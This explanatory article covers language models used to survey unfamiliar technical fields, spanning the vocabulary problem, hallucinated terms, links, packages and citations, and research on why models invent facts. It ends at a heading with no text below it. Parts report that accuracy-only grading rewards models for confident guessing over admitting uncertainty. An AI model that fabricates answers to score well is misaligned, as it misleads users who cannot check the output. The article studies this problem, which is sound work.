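# Using language models to survey an unfamiliar technical field: invented terms, tools and links, and how to check them

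## Finding your way in a field whose words you do not know

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do coding assistants. People new to a technical field often ask these models what the field calls things, which tools exist and what to read. Models are good at answering such questions, but they also name some terms, software packages, links and papers that do not exist, and give some instructions for software that has since changed. The common word for such output is *hallucination*, meaning fluent text that is false or that refers to something that does not exist.

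Suppose two charities merge, and an employee has to combine their lists of donors. Many donors appear on both lists, but with different spellings, old addresses or surnames from before they married. Researchers have studied this problem for decades, and there is good free software for it. Statisticians call it record linkage, computer scientists often call it entity resolution, and people who clean up a single list call it deduplication. The employee knows none of these names, so they search for something like "same person twice different spelling two spreadsheets" and most likely get advice about spreadsheet formulas.

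### The vocabulary problem

A traditional search has to use "the language of the answer", as a librarian who blogs as rhedreen put it in *More GPT thoughts*. The librarian tells biology students to search for an organism by its Latin species name, because that is more likely to bring up scientific articles. This is difficult for newcomers, who can describe what they want to know but haven't yet learned the field's terms.

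Bates (1996), in *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access*, traced the trouble to a difference between the person who labels a document and the person who looks for it. The indexer has the document in hand and can check every detail, while the searcher has to describe something they don't know and can indicate only roughly what is missing. Bates tried this out on the web of the day with four reasonable wordings of one question about free speech online, including "freedom of speech" with "Internet" and "First Amendment" with "Web". The first ten results for each wording gave forty different addresses in all.

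Search companies have since added a lot of synonym matching to their engines, so the same test would probably give milder results now. Synonym matching helps less in the donor case, because no dictionary lists "same person twice" and "record linkage" as synonyms.

People rarely choose the same word for the same thing. This difficulty is called the vocabulary problem, after *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987), a classic study of the words people spontaneously chose for things in five domains. In every domain, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A system that recognises only its designer's favourite word will therefore fail 80 to 90 percent of the time in many common situations.

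*Statistical Semantics* (1983), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, reported data on two sets of text-editing commands, common objects, goods for swap or sale, and recipes. The chance that two people used the same word for the same thing ranged from 0.07 for one of the editing sets to 0.18 for the recipes.

The paper shows mathematically that a designer can achieve little by picking a better word. If people use word *i* for a thing with probability *pᵢ*, two people agree with probability Σ*pᵢ*². Every term in that sum is positive, so the square of the most popular word's share cannot exceed the sum, and the share itself cannot exceed the square root of the agreement rate. For recipes, the square root of 0.18 is about 0.42, so the best single name would, on average, match at most 42 percent of the people looking for a recipe. For the worst editing set, the limit is 27 percent. Actual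 match rates were lower. When the researchers chose the most popular word from half of their data and tried it on the other half, it matched between 15 and 31 percent of the time.

Trying three words instead of one raised the chance of a match to between 0.21 and 0.45, depending on the data set. A patient newcomer does roughly the same at a search engine. Furnas and colleagues recommended that systems also accept more words, by storing every word people actually use for a thing as an alias.

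Aliases have drawbacks, which Brennan (1996) identified from the 1987 results in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*. Twenty synonyms for a single command raised the chance of a match to only about 80 percent. In an application with just 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15 percent of the time.

Experts have this problem too. The recipe study in *Statistical Semantics* included expert cooks, and their words served other people no better than novices' words did. When experts chose words for other experts, one expert's word matched another's 11 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for novices writing for novices. However, these people were naming things off the top of their heads. A technical field usually has a few settled terms, and someone who knows them can find its literature fairly easily. The figures measure a newcomer's chance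 of guessing such a term unaided, which is poor.

Settled terms also differ between fields. *Words as Bridges* (Bao, Shiue and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in research on creativity, psychologists write about "examples" and engineers about "inspirations" and "precedents", meaning much the same thing. The same word can also have different meanings. A "stimulus" in psychology is something shown to a participant in an experiment, while in management research it is a fiscal measure. So an expert searching a neighbouring field can be worse off than a beginner in one respect, since a familiar word may bring up plenty of results about the wrong thing.

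### Why a language model helps

A model can take a description of a problem and return the technical terms for it, even if the description shares no words with them. The employee can describe the whole situation, including the misspelled donor names, and get back "record linkage" and the other names for it.

Bates had pointed out that people normally show this ability in conversation. If one person says "forest" and the other says "woods", neither notices the difference. Bates wanted information systems to have a similar "hub" of vocabulary that would lead from whatever word the searcher used to the terms in the index. A language model works reasonably well as such a hub, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

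There is some direct evidence, though only from two case studies, that language models can match terms between research fields. Bao and colleagues built a search engine that takes a term from one field and finds its nearest counterparts in another by aligning statistical maps of how each field uses its words. In the case studies, done with interdisciplinary scholars, it did better than simpler methods that ignored the difference between the fields. It did only about as well as a strong general-purpose language model, even though it was built for this task.

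rhedreen arrived at a similar use from a complaint. Someone had described ChatGPT as a tool that shows what an answer looks like, as opposed to giving an accurate one, which sounds useless. To a librarian it sounded like a way to learn which words the answer is likely to use, and which related concepts to think about, before the real search starts. The worry was that people would not go on to the real search. They would read something plausible and stop.

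Older experiments give some support to that worry. Brennan had people ask questions of what they believed was a computer database, while a human operator wrote the replies. When the operator asked about a word ("by college, do you mean school?"), people typing at a keyboard switched to the system's word 94 percent of the time. When the operator used a different word without comment, the figure was 37 percent, even though the system had plainly understood them. This mostly helps newcomers, who are asking in order to learn the field's terms. But people will presumably pick up an invented term just as readily, and a newcomer has no earlier knowledge that would contradict it.

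### How many people look things up this way

The best recent figures on how people look for answers concern software developers, who often work in unfamiliar areas. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 83 percent of 16,664 respondents said they search online for answers and 70 percent said they ask an AI. Among the AI users, 63 percent use chatbots and 66 percent use coding agents, which are assistants that write and run code with some independence.

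Learning is closer to the newcomer's task. In February 2026 Stack Overflow polled almost 900 of its users with a questionnaire it had designed with OpenAI. *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 64 percent use AI to learn, up from 44 percent in 2025 and 37 percent in 2024. The earlier figures come from the much larger annual survey, so the size of the increase is approximate. The most common reason people gave was "starting from scratch". Among mid-career developers, 39 percent turn to AI first, while among experienced developers 29 percent turn first to AI and 30 percent to technical documentation.

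In Stack Overflow's annual *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), only 1 percent of respondents said they use AI alone, and 58 percent said they use it together with documentation. The most popular answer to a question about trust, chosen by 48 percent, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". That is a sensible policy for a programmer working on familiar code, but a newcomer can't apply it without first finding out what counts as verification in the new field.

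All of these respondents chose to take part, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. The figures describe keen programmers, so they don't apply directly to the charity's employee.

### The three parts of an overview

What a newcomer asks for comes down to three lists, which together make an *overview*.

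The *glossary* defines the field's terms. For record linkage, it would include "blocking", which means comparing only records that share something, such as a postcode. Blocking makes it feasible to match two lists of 100,000 donors, which contain ten billion possible pairs. An outsider would not think to search for the word, and it means something else in the design of experiments.

The *solution list* covers what already exists, so that the newcomer doesn't rebuild it. Here it would include Splink, a free Python package developed by analysts at the UK Ministry of Justice.

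The *documents to read* are manuals, standards and papers, preferably with links. For this field they would include Splink's documentation and "A Theory for Record Linkage", a 1969 paper by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter that sets out the statistical model Splink still uses.

The lists depend on one another. A wrong term in the glossary misdirects the search for tools, and a tool's documentation is often the quickest way to check whether people really use a term.

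### Memory and search

A language model can give two kinds of answer to the same question. An *answer from memory* comes only from the model's training, so it cannot include anything newer than the training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the training data. The model also reproduces any web address in it without opening the page. For an *answer with search*, the model first queries the web or a collection of documents.

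Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, divide the process of answering with web search into stages. The model first decides whether its internal knowledge is enough. If not, it writes one or more queries, often revising them after seeing the results, and then combines what it finds with what it learned in training. The model usually decides for itself whether to search, and models differ widely in how often they do. Given the same 1,000 prompts, one searched for 14 percent of them and another for 83 percent. A newcomer who hasn't asked for a search, or looked for signs of one, may not know whether an answer draws on search results or only on the model's training.

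Two of those stages matter if you don't know the field's vocabulary. The model chooses the search words, so even an answer that uses search relies on the model's memory of the field's terms. In the last stage, the model combines what it found with what it remembers, so a single answer can contain a current link next to a function name from several years ago.

### Four kinds of error

Someone who has to check an overview will find it more useful to separate errors by what it takes to catch them than to call them all "hallucinations". That word suits an invented package well enough, but it doesn't suit a dead link if the model reproduced the address correctly and the page has since been removed.

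A *fabricated* item never existed. For example, a model might recommend a Python package with a sensible name, and perhaps give the command to install it, when nobody has ever published a package under that name. You can check for the package in the language's package registry, the public index its packages are installed from, which for Python is PyPI. Terms, links and papers can be fabricated too, and each has its own kind of index or record.

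A *stale link* is one that used to work. For example, a model might give the address of a manual on a university server that the research group has since shut down. Both this link and a fabricated one lead to an error page, so clicking can't distinguish them. An archived copy of the page shows that the link is stale. It is worth taking a minute to look for one, because the document behind a stale link is real and may have moved.

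An *outdated detail* is a statement about a library (a package of code for use in other programs) that was true of an earlier version but no longer is. For example, code for version 3 of Splink typically begins by creating an object called `DuckDBLinker`, which the maintainers replaced with a general `Linker` in version 4. A newcomer who follows the old instructions will find that the package exists and its documentation opens, but the code fails on its first lines. Looking up the package name in the registry won't reveal the problem, so the newcomer has to compare the instructions with the documentation for the installed version.

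An *unsupported citation* points to a real source that does not contain the claim. For example, an answer might cite Fellegi and Sunter for the claim that a laptop can link a million records in about a minute. The authors, year and journal are all correct, but the paper appeared in 1969, before there were laptops. The claim may still be true, since Splink's developers say much the same about their software. Most unsupported citations are less obvious, and the only way to catch them is to read the source.

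## Why models invent names and addresses

A language model writes a link the same way it writes a sentence, by adding one small piece at a time. The pieces are *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the text so far, and the software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities at each step:

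*p*(*w*₁*w*₂…*wₙ*) = *p*(*w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *p*(*wₙ* | *w*₁…*wₙ*₋₁)

Generating text doesn't involve checking whether a name or address refers to anything real. The training text contains so many addresses that a model can easily write a well-formed one. To write a real one, it needs to have memorised that address, or at least the parts that don't follow a pattern.

### One address, part by part

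Suppose the charity's employee asks for the manual page on blocking in DonorLink, an imaginary matching package. Answering from memory, a model might give `docs.donorlink.example/en/stable/user-guide/blocking.html`. (Internet standards reserve the ending `.example` for illustrations. A real answer would have something like `.org` there.)

| Part | Why it is a likely continuation | What the pattern leaves open |
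|---|---|---|
| `docs.` | Many projects' manuals have addresses that start this way | Whether this project keeps its manual on a code-hosting site instead |
| `donorlink` | The name is in the question | Whether the owners added a hyphen or shortened the name |
| `.example` | Every site name needs an ending, and only a few are common | Which ending the owners registered |
| `/en/stable/` | Documentation sites often sort pages by language and version | Whether this one does, and whether it uses `latest` instead |
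| `/user-guide/` | Most manuals have a section like this | Whether the folder is `guide`, `tutorials` or `topics` |
| `blocking.html` | Blocking is the subject of the question | Whether a page on blocking exists, and under what file name |

A person who had read a lot of manuals would make similar guesses. But if each of the six guesses independently has a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. One wrong part in an address usually leads to an error page, whereas in ordinary prose a near miss, such as "handbook" for "manual", does no harm.

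Package names are shorter but pose the same difficulty. One real package for the employee's task is the Python Record Linkage Toolkit, which you install as `recordlinkage`. The name `record-linkage-toolkit` would have fit the naming conventions just as well.

Some parts of a reference can be worked out from others. Fellegi and Sunter's 1969 paper is in volume 64 of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. That journal publishes one volume a year, so a model that has the year right could in principle work out the volume. No such rule gives the page numbers, 1183 to 1210.

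### Facts that turn up only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical reason to expect errors on *arbitrary* facts, which can't be inferred from the rest of the training data. Its example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where and when. The argument concerns *base models*, which have only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, where they learn to predict text.

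Pretraining pushes a model towards *calibration*. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the statements it produces with a given probability appear about that often, on average, in text like its training data.

Training text always leaves some facts out, so a calibrated model must give some probability to statements that were not in it. Alan Turing's method estimates this probability from the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample, which is close to the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about 20 percent of the birthdays in further text would be new. About 20 percent of a calibrated model's birthday statements will therefore be ones that were not in its training text.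 Nearly all of these will be false, because the model cannot distinguish the true ones and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

In its simplest form, the bound holds with at least 99 percent probability:

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − *C* − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

*n* is the number of training documents, and *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. *C* measures how far the model is from calibration. *F* and *H* are the numbers of true facts and plausible falsehoods of the kind in question. If *M* is 0.2, the model is perfectly calibrated, there are 100,000 plausible falsehoods for every true fact, and *n* is one million, the rate is at least 0.2 − 0 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.19.

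The proof assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that every training document is true, contains at most one fact and comes independently from a source that never changes. These assumptions mostly make the model's task easier than it really is, so they don't weaken the conclusion much. The proof also assumes that falsehoods far outnumber facts and, more importantly, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That last assumption fits birthdays better than documentation addresses, because a model can learn a site's naming patterns and guess its addresses better than chance.

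The bound also doesn't explain invented references. Kalai and Vempala point out that authors and publishers advertise papers, so most references appear many times in training text, and there is "no inherent statistical necessity" to get their titles wrong. The same is presumably true of popular packages. The bound is more relevant to a page deep in a small project's manual, which may well appear only once. For references, they suggest that the cause is limited capacity, because a network has to store a great deal besides article titles and may not store all the titles reliably.

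Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under the same assumptions about facts and falsehoods, a model that ever produces statements from outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. They call producing such statements "innovation". More training data alone doesn't solve the problem. Within this framework, the only safe model is one that repeats what it has seen, which would be of limited use to someone describing a problem in their own words.

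### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to other kinds of error by connecting writing with a simpler task. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the training source and the other half are errors picked at random. You can use any language model to take this quiz: if the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, count its answer as "valid". The model's error rate when writing then satisfies

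err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where errᵢᵢᵥ is its error rate on the "is it valid?" quiz, |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and δ compares the model's output with the training source. It is the difference between the shares of each that lie above the quiz threshold, so it is a weak measure of miscalibration.

The factor of 2 appears in both ways of failing the quiz. If the model accepts a falsehood, it gives that falsehood a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|, while the quiz includes it with a probability of only 1/(2|*E*|), so the mistake counts at least twice as much in writing as on the quiz. If the model instead rejects valid statements, it gives each of them very little probability. A calibrated model still puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training source does. Valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of it, and the rest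 goes to falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears again because valid statements make up only half the quiz.

The result holds for base models of any design, provided the training text is free of errors. A good model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns, but it fails on birthdays that were never in the training text because they follow no pattern.

A further theorem in the same paper recovers the "seen once" result for models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". With at least 99 percent probability,

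err ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *sr* is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples *N*, and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. For birthdays, |*E*| is 364. With *sr* at 0.2, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the bound is about 0.18. Kalai and Vempala's earlier formula gives nothing useful for birthdays, because 300/364 is already 0.82.

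These results don't make hallucination inevitable in a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with the theorems because such a system is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, so δ is large and the bound doesn't guarantee any errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

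The "seen once" bound also applies only when the model can't look up the missing fact. If a search has returned the right address, the model only has to copy it. Kalai and Vempala think their results support having a model consult a database of facts as it writes, even one built entirely from the training data.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and produce fewer falsehoods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the 2025 paper, argues that guessing survives this stage partly because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

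Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of getting a documentation link right. Under this grading a guess scores 0.1 on average and abstention scores 0, so the model should guess. If the test takes off 3 points for an error, the same guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6, and abstention is clearly better. In general, with a penalty of *L*, guessing pays only if the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75 percent for a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75 percent threshold as 2, which is a slip.)

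Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential language model tests in 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing still scores better on such tests by guessing.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four leading models of late 2025 answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors, but it also lowered accuracy in all four models. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49 to 42 percent, so the safeguard would make it look worse on an ordinary leaderboard. With a one-point penalty for each error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 and also improved the other three models' scores.

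The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise caution. It involved no training, so it can't show how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from developers trying to raise those scores. Some probably does, since developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model.

### Features for known and unknown names

Chatbots sometimes decline to answer, so something inside them must separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this mechanism in three small open models: Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into a large number of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a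 topic or a tone.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones, across all four categories. An unknown-name feature responded even to slightly altered names, such as "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

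They then turned these features up in the chat version of the smallest model and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. With the unknown-name feature turned up, the model refused almost every question, and it even refused one about a well-known basketball player. With the known-name feature turned up, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it normally declined to discuss. Overall, though, turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. All these effects were weaker in the two larger models.

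In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. According to a summary in the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model refuses by default, and features for known names suppress the refusal.

A model may invent an answer when a name is familiar but it hasn't learned the requested fact. When Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper by other people. The known-name features were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to answer. Without any intervention, it had declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher. Asking for the address of a page in Splink's manual is similar, since a model may have learned a lot about Splink without memorising the address.

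A model can also recognise a name and still have the wrong facts about it. The forum post reports that the small Gemma model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic, and that turning the recognition features up or down still affects this wrong answer.

These experiments all concern names that appear in the question. A newcomer who asks which packages exist gives the model no package name to recognise, so this safeguard may not help much.

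### Neurons behind wrong references

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write about 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics, and checked each part of a reference, such as the title or author list, separately. When asked for 15 references at a time, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got 40 percent of titles right but only 13 percent of author lists. That fits the step-by-step account, because an author list contains many arbitrary choices and one wrong name makes the whole list wrong.

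The researchers next trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from this model's internal activity whether a particular field of a reference, such as the title or year, was wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. So the model has internal signals of error, but apparently no one signal that a reference is made up. A warning system that works for titles could miss a wrong author or year.

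Finally, they identified neurons, out of nearly 1.8 million, whose activity correlated with errors: 224 for titles, 78 for authors and fewer than 130 for each of the other fields. They tested these neurons on a small sample where the model did better than usual on titles. Multiplying the title neurons' activity by four cut title accuracy from 76 to 5 percent, while switching them off raised it to 83 percent. Switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5 to 23.7 percent.

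These interventions are weaker evidence than the probes. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the improvements amount to roughly six references each. Accuracy for years and venues fell when the researchers switched off the neurons for those fields. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero, which looks more like general damage to the model's recall than a specific effect on titles. The researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Switching off random neurons did worse than switching off the chosen ones in four of the five fields, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

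### Larger and newer models

The statistical bounds don't depend on a model's size, but they apply to base models, and people normally use chatbots that have had further training. The internal evidence comes from models that are now at least a generation old, most of them small. The effects Ferrando found were weaker at 9 billion parameters than at 2 billion, so today's largest models may not have the same features, let alone the same neurons.

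The tendency to guess persisted in much larger models. When Kalai and colleagues told the four leading models of late 2025 that each error carried a 3-point penalty, the models abstained more often than when errors had no penalty. Without the safeguard of answering twice, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

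## Building a glossary with a model

A newcomer needs the glossary before the other two lists, because it supplies the words to search with. To build one with a language model, you can describe something and ask what the field calls it, or give the model a document and ask it to pick out the terms. The first method relies mostly on the model's memory. The second relies on it much less, but needs a suitable document, which a complete newcomer usually doesn't have.

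### One missing word at a time

In 2025 the software developer Kerrick Long described a procedure for the first way and called it "Domain Language Mining". You choose one thing you don't have a word for and write a narrow prompt about it. The prompt includes examples from fields you already know, each pairing a thing with its word. You give the prompt to several models, then look up their suggestions in dictionaries and in practitioners' writing.

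In Long's example, the missing word was for a single part of a blog series. After asking the models and looking up the candidates, Long chose "installment". Suitable pairs for a question like this would be a book and its chapters, or a television series and its episodes.

A blog series is a forgiving case. "Part" or "episode" would have done nearly as well, and any English speaker can judge the options. The charity's employee has a harder task, because only the field's own word leads to its literature. Suppose the employee wants the word for comparing only those records that share a postcode. The employee knows fundraising, so the prompt might read:

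"In fundraising, someone who gave last year but not this year is a lapsed donor, and a gift left in a will is a legacy. When people match records about the same person, what do they call comparing only the records that share something, such as a postcode? Give up to five terms and say who uses each one."

A good answer would be "blocking", perhaps with "indexing", a broader term that some researchers use for any method of reducing the number of comparisons. The example pairs show the model that the answer should be a short, established term. Without them, it might reply with a paragraph on why comparing every pair of records is slow.

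Some evidence supports asking about one thing at a time. Heinisch (2025), in *Large language models for terminology work*, asked three chatbots for terms from Austrian and British higher education and found that a series of small prompts worked better than a single prompt asking for everything.

The evidence on worked examples is mixed. *Exploring the power of generative artificial intelligence for automatic term extraction* (De Pourcq, Grégoire and Zilio, 2025) tested six free chatbots on picking the terms out of short texts, given no sample terms, one, six, or six with a sentence for each. In several tests, the best results came with no sample or just one. Finding terms in a text is a different task from recalling a word, so the result doesn't count against Long's pairs, but it gives no reason to spend long collecting them.

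Asking several models produces more candidate terms, and so does asking one model several times, since Heinisch got different answers to identical prompts. The checking stage deals with whether a term is more likely to be right because several models suggest it.

### A trial on hotel checkout

A broader question can produce worse answers, as *Don't overestimate domain knowledge* (Dudycz, 2026) shows. Dudycz, a software architect, had once built software for hotels and wanted to refresh that knowledge for a workshop. Dudycz asked Claude Opus, a large model from Anthropic, how different hotel systems handle a guest's checkout, and told it to consult the documentation of popular systems, the hotel industry's open specifications and the relevant laws.

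Hotel checkout mainly involves confirming that the guest has paid, closing the account, issuing an invoice and sending someone to clean the room. The model covered these steps but gave just as much detail on marketing consent, loyalty points, data retention and reports to regulators. Dudycz had trouble finding the main process among the rest.

Most of the terms were real. Many belonged to OPERA, an Oracle hotel system that is widely documented online and, according to Dudycz, dominates the market. Dudycz's main example is "folio", the word for a guest's account. OPERA's designers supposedly chose the word, and hotel staff picked it up over thirty years. That history is doubtful, because bookkeepers called a ledger page a folio long before hotels had computers. But the model did rely heavily on OPERA's vocabulary. When Dudycz objected to the model's terms, it replaced them with other OPERA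 terms.

The model also presented one product's behaviour as a rule of the hotel business. It said the system adds room and tax charges for day-use reservations when someone opens the billing screen. Dudycz found this odd and guessed that it was a compromise from the days when each hotel ran the software on its own server. Someone new to the business would have no reason to question the claim.

The model also drew on three other systems, Mews, Apaleo and Cloudbeds, and in places it combined one system's terms with another's procedures. This is harder to catch than an invented word because you can find both the term and the procedure, but in different manuals.

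The model seems to have invented one command, "Drain Pending Postings", which its answer included as a step before checkout. Dudycz writes that cashiers talk about draining the interfaces, but they mean checking that nothing is outstanding. The model had apparently turned their shorthand into a software command. A modern system should not need one, because charges reach the bill throughout the stay. Dudycz was judging from experience, though, and allowed that some system might still have such an option.

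This was one person's trial with one model, so we can't tell from it how common these errors are. It does show that a reader needs to know a lot to notice them, since Dudycz had built a checkout system and still wanted to double-check the details. Even so, Dudycz recommends models for getting the general picture of a field, learning its jargon and discovering what you don't know, provided you then talk to people who do the work.

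### Four ways a glossary fails

Dudycz's trial and Heinisch's tests suggest four kinds of failure. The examples below are imaginary entries in a glossary of record linkage.

| Failure | Example | What a search for the word turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated term | "Pair throttling", for comparing only records that share a postcode | Little or nothing in this sense |
| Real term, wrong definition | "Blocking", defined as grouping similar subjects in an experiment | Plenty of real uses, in two fields |
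| One vendor's word given as the field's word | "Comparison level", from Splink's manual, given as the standard name for a degree of similarity | Real uses, many of them about one product |
| Wrong relation between terms | "Record linkage" and "entity resolution", given as two methods to choose between | Plenty of real uses of both |

Only the first entry fails a check that the word exists. The other three contain real words, so a newcomer has to check them by reading how people use those words.

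Invented terms often combine real parts. When Heinisch asked ChatGPT which concepts come under university admission in Austria, its list included *fachgebundene Universitätsreife*, roughly "subject-specific qualification for university". Austrians don't use that term; the correct one, itself uncommon, is *fachgebundene Hochschulreife*, which has a different word for the institution. A model that writes one likely piece after another can easily make this kind of mistake. ChatGPT also translated the British terms "conditional offer" and "unconditional offer" word for word, producing two German phrases that nobody in Austria uses for admissions.

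The third failure can also occur with words specific to a country or institution, rather than a vendor, which appear in a glossary as if everyone used them. Heinisch's chatbots kept mixing German terms into the Austrian lists, including *numerus clausus*, a restriction on admission that exists in Germany but not in Austria. Heinisch tried several ways of specifying Austria in the prompt, but none helped much.

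Heinisch didn't count errors, and one of the three chatbots ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date, so these examples are better evidence of which errors can occur than of how often they occur today.

Asking who uses each term, as the employee did in the prompt, takes little effort and helps guard against the third failure. The model may get that wrong too, but the employee can check a claim such as "used in Splink's documentation". A newcomer can also introduce a non-existent term by misremembering a real one, and the model may or may not point this out.

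### Picking terms out of a document

Researchers call the second way of building a glossary *term extraction*. They usually compare a program's list with one that a person has made from the same text. *Precision* is the share of the program's terms that are right, and *recall* is the share of the person's terms that the program found. A common combined score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

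which is low if either of the two is low.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Terminology Extraction from Multilingual Technical Standards* (Kwiatek and Kodura, 2026) starts with an easy case. Kwiatek and Kodura gave three chatbots the English and Polish versions of a European standard that defines 100 terms for floor screeds, the layers that builders lay under a floor's surface. The standard already lists its terms in a table, so the chatbots only had to copy them into a glossary.

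Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed several tries with the researchers' prompt, but it produced a complete and accurate glossary on the first try with a prompt it had written itself. Gemini 3 Pro also got the structure right, but it gave its output as code that the user had to run. ChatGPT 5.2 first produced a sample of six terms and needed more prompting to produce all 100. It also couldn't read the Polish file, which contained terms a committee had already approved, so it translated the English entries into Polish itself.

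The researchers then tried about 900 words of ordinary English text from websites on floor underlays and related materials. A person found 59 terms in it. Sketch Engine, an established program that uses statistics to pick out terms, proposed 553 candidates, of which 51 were good, giving a recall of 86 percent and a precision of 9 percent. Among newer versions of the three chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 41 terms, ChatGPT 5.3 gave 20 and Gemini 3 Flash gave only nine.

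Kwiatek and Kodura report 92.7 percent precision and 47.5 percent recall for Claude, but they count correct terms differently in the two figures. Of Claude's 41 terms, 28 matched the person's list, and another ten were valid terms that the person had missed. Those ten count as correct in the precision figure (38/41) but are left out of the recall figure (28/59).

If only matches count, precision falls to 68 percent (28/41), recall stays at 47.5 percent, and F1 is 0.56. If the ten extra terms are added to the list of right answers, precision stays at 92.7 percent, recall rises to 55 percent (38/69), and F1 is 0.69. Either way, Claude found only about half the terms, but most of those it listed were sound.

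The three terms that the researchers rejected show how much this depends on judgement. One was "SA2.5", a grade of cleanliness for blasted steel. A terminologist may not count a grade as a term, but a newcomer would probably want to know what it means.

*Large Language Models Are Good Term Extractors* (Rigouts Terryn, 2026) reports a larger evaluation of GPT-5 and models from the French company Mistral, covering four subject areas and three languages. F1 ranged from 0.36 to 0.72. For comparison, people who mark up terms by hand reach an agreement of only about 0.59 with one another. Many of the models' apparent errors were defensible decisions about where a term begins or ends. Most of the apparent hallucinations were valid terms that the model had put into standard form, as Claude did in the flooring text when it turned "chemically etched" into "chemical etching". A few were real hallucinations.

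In 2025 tests by De Pourcq and colleagues, no chatbot was best across subjects and languages, and some gave much longer lists than others. One English text of about 2,000 words on board games contained 210 different terms. Given the same prompt, DeepSeek listed 100 terms with a precision of 94 percent and a recall of 45 percent, while Google's NotebookLM listed 364 with a precision of 47 percent and a recall of 82 percent. A professional translator might prefer the long list and delete the bad entries. A newcomer can't recognise them, so the short list is safer, and a second document will supply some of the missing terms.

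Extracting terms from a document makes fabricated terms rarer, and easier to catch because you can search the document for each one. But even a perfect extraction from OPERA's manual gives you the vendor's terms, which may not be the ones the field uses. The employee could reduce this problem by taking terms from Splink's documentation and from a survey article by researchers with no connection to Splink, and noting which terms appear in both.

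The two ways of building a glossary work well together. The employee asks a model for one term, such as "record linkage", searches with that term to find an introductory document, and then has the model extract the rest of the vocabulary from that document.

### Definitions that are not in the document

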